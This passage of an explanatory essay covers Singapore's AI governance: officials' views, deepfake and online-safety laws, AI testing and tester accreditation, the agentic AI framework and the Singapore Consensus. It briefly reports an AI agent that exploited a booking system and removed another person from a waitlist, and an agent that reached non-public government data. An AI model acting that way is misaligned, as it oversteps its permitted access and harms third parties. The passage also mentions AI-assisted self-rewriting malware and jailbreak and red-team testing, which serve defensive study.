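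In the essay, Leong mentions dangers such as data breaches, bias, abuse and deepfakes. He does not discuss catastrophic risk, alignment or loss of control (where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down), which are further from an officer's daily work.

He almost certainly knew about the larger risks, since he cites the conference that listed them and was a permanent secretary at both government bodies that organised it. He probably left them out of the essay because of his audience. An officer deciding whether to build a grant chatbot doesn't need a view on whether advanced AI might escape human control. The omission is weak evidence about what he thinks, and Singapore continued to work on these risks, including through the Singapore Consensus on safety research in 2025.

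### Meetings with China

Leong also met foreign officials as permanent secretary, but the published accounts reveal little about his views. In October 2022 Wang Lei, China's coordinator for cyber affairs, paid him a courtesy call during Singapore International Cyber Week. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *MFA Coordinator for Cyber Affairs Wang Lei Paid Courtesy Call* (2022), the two sides agreed that their countries needed to cooperate more, given the geopolitical situation and a weak world economy. The summary covers cyber and digital matters in general but doesn't mention AI or quote either man.

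The two countries later began a Digital Policy Dialogue, and AI governance was one of two main subjects at its first meeting, in Beijing on 27 June 2024. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024) records an agreement to promote mutual learning among companies and research institutes, and to understand each other's governance frameworks better. The commitments were modest, and neither side agreed to change any rules.

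AI governance was no longer a main subject when the dialogue met again in Chongqing in September 2025. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025) describes talks on data flows and digital trade, where AI came up mainly as a way to make logistics cheaper and more efficient. Singapore also explained how it was carrying out its national AI strategy.

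Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, co-chaired both meetings for Singapore. Neither release mentions Leong, so it is unclear whether he attended, and there are no known published remarks by him from either meeting. There is also no known transcript of a speech, panel or interview in which he discusses rules for civilian AI.

### The July 2026 defence speech

Leong spoke about AI at some length at the defence symposium in July 2026. He told an audience of military officers and officials that technology was increasingly becoming "an actor in its own right". In his January 2025 essay, he had called AI "but one tool".

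He was thinking mainly of agentic AI, which plans and takes actions on a user's behalf, often over many steps. He said such systems were already hunting for malware and analysing millions of log entries by themselves. They also helped attackers, because one person with an advanced model could now do in minutes what had once taken a team months. His example was PROMPTFLUX, malware that used a live AI model to rewrite parts of its own code and avoid detection.

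As in the essay, he told organisations to redesign how they operate, not just adopt new tools. He also insisted that people and institutions are responsible for AI, and that senior officials and commanders could not leave it to IT teams. This resembles his view that agency heads must own the risk in grey cases. But the head of a housing agency can take a month to decide about a chatbot, while a commander may have seconds, and Leong warned that AI shortens the time available for decisions. He asked how to design for accountability under those conditions and pointed to international forums working on it, but did not propose an answer.

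In this speech, he also came closest to discussing loss of control. Shortly after saying that AI agents could have access to sensitive data and carry out lethal tasks, he said, "In the military domain, if we lose control, we risk chaos". His concern was human responsibility for what autonomous systems do. He did not discuss whether such systems might resist correction or pursue goals that nobody gave them, which is what alignment researchers usually worry about.

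Leong was also blunter about rules than he had been in 2025. He said the absence of rules and norms in the digital domain creates danger, not freedom. He was talking about how states behave towards each other, and the rules he wanted Southeast Asian defence ministries to put into practice were 11 voluntary United Nations norms for cyberspace. It would be a stretch to read the remark as a call for hard regulation of AI companies.

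## Testing schemes and new laws, late 2024 to 2026

From late 2024 Singapore passed two laws against particular online harms, while continuing to issue voluntary guidance for AI in general. Teo announced most of these measures, and her ministry's agencies wrote the guidance. Leong was still permanent secretary when the two laws, the first testing schemes and the agentic AI framework were introduced. He moved to the defence ministry before the accreditation of testers and the debate over stronger rules in late 2026.

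### Laws against deepfakes and online abuse

Leong gave one example of a harm that called for legislation, deepfakes, and Parliament had already begun to legislate against them. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act of October 2024 bans realistic fakes of election candidates from the issue of the writ of election until the polls close. A post breaks the ban if it is online election advertising, shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, and is realistic enough for some members of the public to believe. The ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. It also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software, because the law targets the deception regardless of the tool used.

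The ban applies to anyone who publishes or shares such a post. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order individuals, social media companies and internet providers to remove or block it. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act of November 2025 applies all year round and protects ordinary people. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including the abuse of intimate images and "inauthentic material abuse", which means realistic fake depictions of a person that are likely to harm them. Victims can complain to a new Online Safety Commission, which can order whoever posted the material, the administrator of an online group or the platform to act. Individuals who ignore an order face a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison,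 or both, and companies face a fine of up to S$500,000. Victims can also sue. The government planned to apply the law to the 13 harms in stages, starting with five that include harassment and intimate image abuse.

Both laws regulate what people publish and what platforms carry. Neither requires companies to test their image generators or stop them from producing fakes of real people. The laws also apply mostly after publication, when a fake may already have spread. Still, a legislature can define a deepfake of a candidate in a few lines, but would struggle to define an "insufficiently tested" chatbot as briefly.

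### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

For chatbots and similar products, Singapore tried to improve testing instead. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, based in Singapore and eight other places. The tests ran from March to May.

The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* went well beyond the AI Verify toolkit's requirements. The application had to be in use or intended for use, so prototypes did not qualify. The testing had to be technical, which ruled out document checklists. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

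Testing the whole application matters because many failures start outside the model. If a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records, for example, the software around the model may fetch the wrong patient's file. The model may then summarise that file accurately, so a safety test of the model alone would miss the error. The Foundation also pointed out that a hospital can tolerate far fewer false statements than a company helpdesk can, so a score that is good enough for a helpdesk may be unacceptable for a hospital.

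IMDA and the Foundation's main practical finding was that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to a report carried by the EDB, Singapore's investment promotion agency. Because experts are scarce and expensive, free software may not be enough for small companies to check their own products.

IMDA used the pilot to draft a voluntary "starter kit" for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit at first covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. Because the companies in the pilot had volunteered, the pilot is better evidence about how to test AI than about how reliable Singapore's AI products are.

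The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the scheme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That count starts in February 2025, so it seems to include the pilot's 17. If it does, the scheme added only about 13 in the following year.

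### Tests in other languages

Developers train and test most models mainly in English, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Telugu. Singapore worked on this problem through two exercises, which GovInsider describes in *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

The first was a joint test with Japan, under an international network of government AI safety institutes. Experts checked whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Part of the purpose was to agree on how to run such tests, because institutes that translate or score prompts differently can't compare their results.

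The other exercise was a red teaming challenge that IMDA ran in November 2024 with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. The models were Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA planned to turn the results into benchmarks and automated tests.

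A small multilingual country is well placed to do this work, and American developers have less reason to. The developers could still ignore the results, since neither exercise required them to fix anything.

### Accrediting the testers

On 18 May 2026, Teo announced an accreditation scheme to help companies that want an outside test find a competent tester. She put their question as "who can I trust as a tester?" in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. The AI Verify Foundation launched the scheme on 14 October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that the first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

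The Foundation checks a firm's testing skills against published guidance such as the starter kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only particular kinds of test, so a firm accredited to check chatbots for leaks of private data is not automatically accredited for other tests.

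AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* acknowledges that an accredited test does not guarantee that a system is safe. The test covers an agreed list of risks at one point in time, and leaves out later updates and problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. A customer who sees that an accredited firm tested a product could easily overestimate what the test shows.

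The scheme also does not change the tester's incentives. The company that wants a good result chooses the tester, pays for the work and helps define its scope. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law requires their audits and sets rules for their independence. No general law in Singapore requires a company to have its AI tested.

Singapore is also trying to spread its testing methods abroad. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, the agency that co-sponsored the proposal, said the standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries adopt the standard, a regulator could one day cite it in a binding rule.

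### The agentic AI framework

A chatbot that makes a mistake gives someone a wrong answer, but an AI agent can act on the mistake by making a payment or deleting a record. On 22 January 2026 Teo launched a framework for agents at Davos. IMDA had written it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists four parts:

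- Limit the risk in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
- Make people accountable, by deciding which steps need human approval.
- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as testing it before launch and letting it reach only approved services.
- Help users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent does and training them.

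Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The retailer could let the agent read order records but not card numbers, and allow it to pay refunds of up to S$100. Staff would approve anything larger. The retailer would test the agent on both honest and dishonest claims, and tell customers how to reach a person.

The approval step is probably the weakest. MDDI warned of "automation bias", the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable. An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds may not read the next one carefully. Adding more approval steps could make this worse, because people pay less attention to each.

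Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* noted. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the new version has more on accountability, technical controls and the risks that arise when several agents work together.

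IMDA followed in October with a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit examines how an agent reached its result, including the tools it used, the data it opened and whether it kept to its permissions. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described one case in which someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test of the outcome alone might have passed the agent, since it was doing what its user had asked.

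### Calls for stronger rules in late 2026

Ng's other examples included an experimental OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Such incidents put pressure on the voluntary approach. In a LinkedIn post on 17 September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations protect passengers. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

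Teo had compared AI with aviation in 2025, but this time she said AI would need something similar. She gave no date and proposed no law. For now, she wanted better testing, more technical expertise in government and practical guidance, citing AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the model frameworks as examples.

In October she used stronger language, saying that AI companies' existing safeguards were insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures. At least three members of parliament had asked about the risks of agents. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told Parliament on 7 October that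 the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

None of these statements committed the government to a general AI law, and most of what it issued in 2026 was voluntary. In July, for instance, IMDA asked chatbot providers to publish a plain-language "info card" on what a chatbot can do, how it uses data and where to report concerns. On 4 November another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

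In late 2026, Singapore still used binding law for specific harms and voluntary guidance for AI in general, though with less conviction about the voluntary approach. Finance fits this pattern least well because the MAS guidelines on AI risk, though not law, have more force than anything IMDA has published. MAS can take a bank's failure to follow them into account when it supervises that bank.

Binding rules may first reach chatbots through online safety law. Chee (2026) reported in *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint* that the European Union placed ChatGPT under its strictest online safety rules on 31 August, and that experts saw this as a model for Singapore. Singapore could extend its existing online safety law in the same direction without writing a general AI law.

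### The Singapore Consensus

Abroad, Singapore looked for agreement on research, which is easier to reach than agreement on rules. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss AI safety. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from both American and Chinese universities. The result was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May, which divides the work into three areas:

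- Risk assessment: measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause.
- Development: specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result.
- Control: monitoring a system once it is in use, and being able to intervene or shut it down.

The areas are meant to back each other up. If researchers fail to build a trustworthy system, good measurement might reveal the problem before release, and monitoring might catch it afterwards.

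A second meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers from 13 countries. IMDA organised it with support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Participants worked on a new version of the Consensus, due in the second half of the year. Roy Choudhury reported that it would add a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning the ability of public systems to withstand AI failures and misuse. It would also cover agents and stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which were approaching the abilities of the best closed ones.

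The Consensus is not binding and includes no calls for companies to delay models or for governments to pass laws, which is probably why people from rival companies and countries could agree on it. Its influence depends on whether anyone funds the research. Teo said in May 2026 that there had been offers to fund the priority projects, but gave no amounts.

On 22 September, 20 national leaders, among them Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a joint declaration with the European Commission on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), they called for common standards and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported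 that in October Wong proposed a pilot for countries to share reports of serious AI incidents. These steps fit Leong's argument that a small state should get involved early in international rules, but neither created a legal duty.

### Does voluntary guidance reach careless firms?

The main objection to Singapore's approach is that only careful companies follow voluntary guidance. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023). He observed that companies kept releasing more powerful AI faster despite hundreds of guides and principles. One reason he gave was that most states are wary of regulating in case innovation moves elsewhere. He was writing about governments in general, but Singapore has also issued such guides and worries about losing business.

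A careless firm can ignore each of Singapore's schemes with few consequences. It does not have to join the sandbox or hire an accredited tester, and its customers may not notice if it publishes no info card. General law still applies if the firm harms someone, but the victim has to know that AI was involved and be able to prove the damage. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that biased software made the decision.

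Figures on uptake are weak evidence against the objection. The sandbox's 30 applications and the 60 companies that commented on the agentic framework do not show what share of companies using AI in Singapore follow the guidance, or whether those that do have fewer failures. Supporters of the info cards include Google, Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines, but according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), these companies had only indicated that they intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next 12 months. They are also large companies with reputations to protect, so they are among the least likely to be careless.

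Officials again reply that a law passed too early may be a bad one, and that testing builds the knowledge needed to write a good one. Teo added in May 2026 that public institutions need enough expertise to judge risks for themselves, or they may regulate too slowly or ineffectively. The pilot gives the officials' argument some support, because a law drafted in 2023 might well have required tests of models alone, and companies could have complied while their applications failed for other reasons.

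The reply remains a weak reason to leave incident reporting voluntary. Singapore already requires companies to report serious data breaches to the PDPC, and it did not wait for the science of cybersecurity to be settled first. A similar duty for serious AI failures would also bind careless firms and those that never volunteer for a test.
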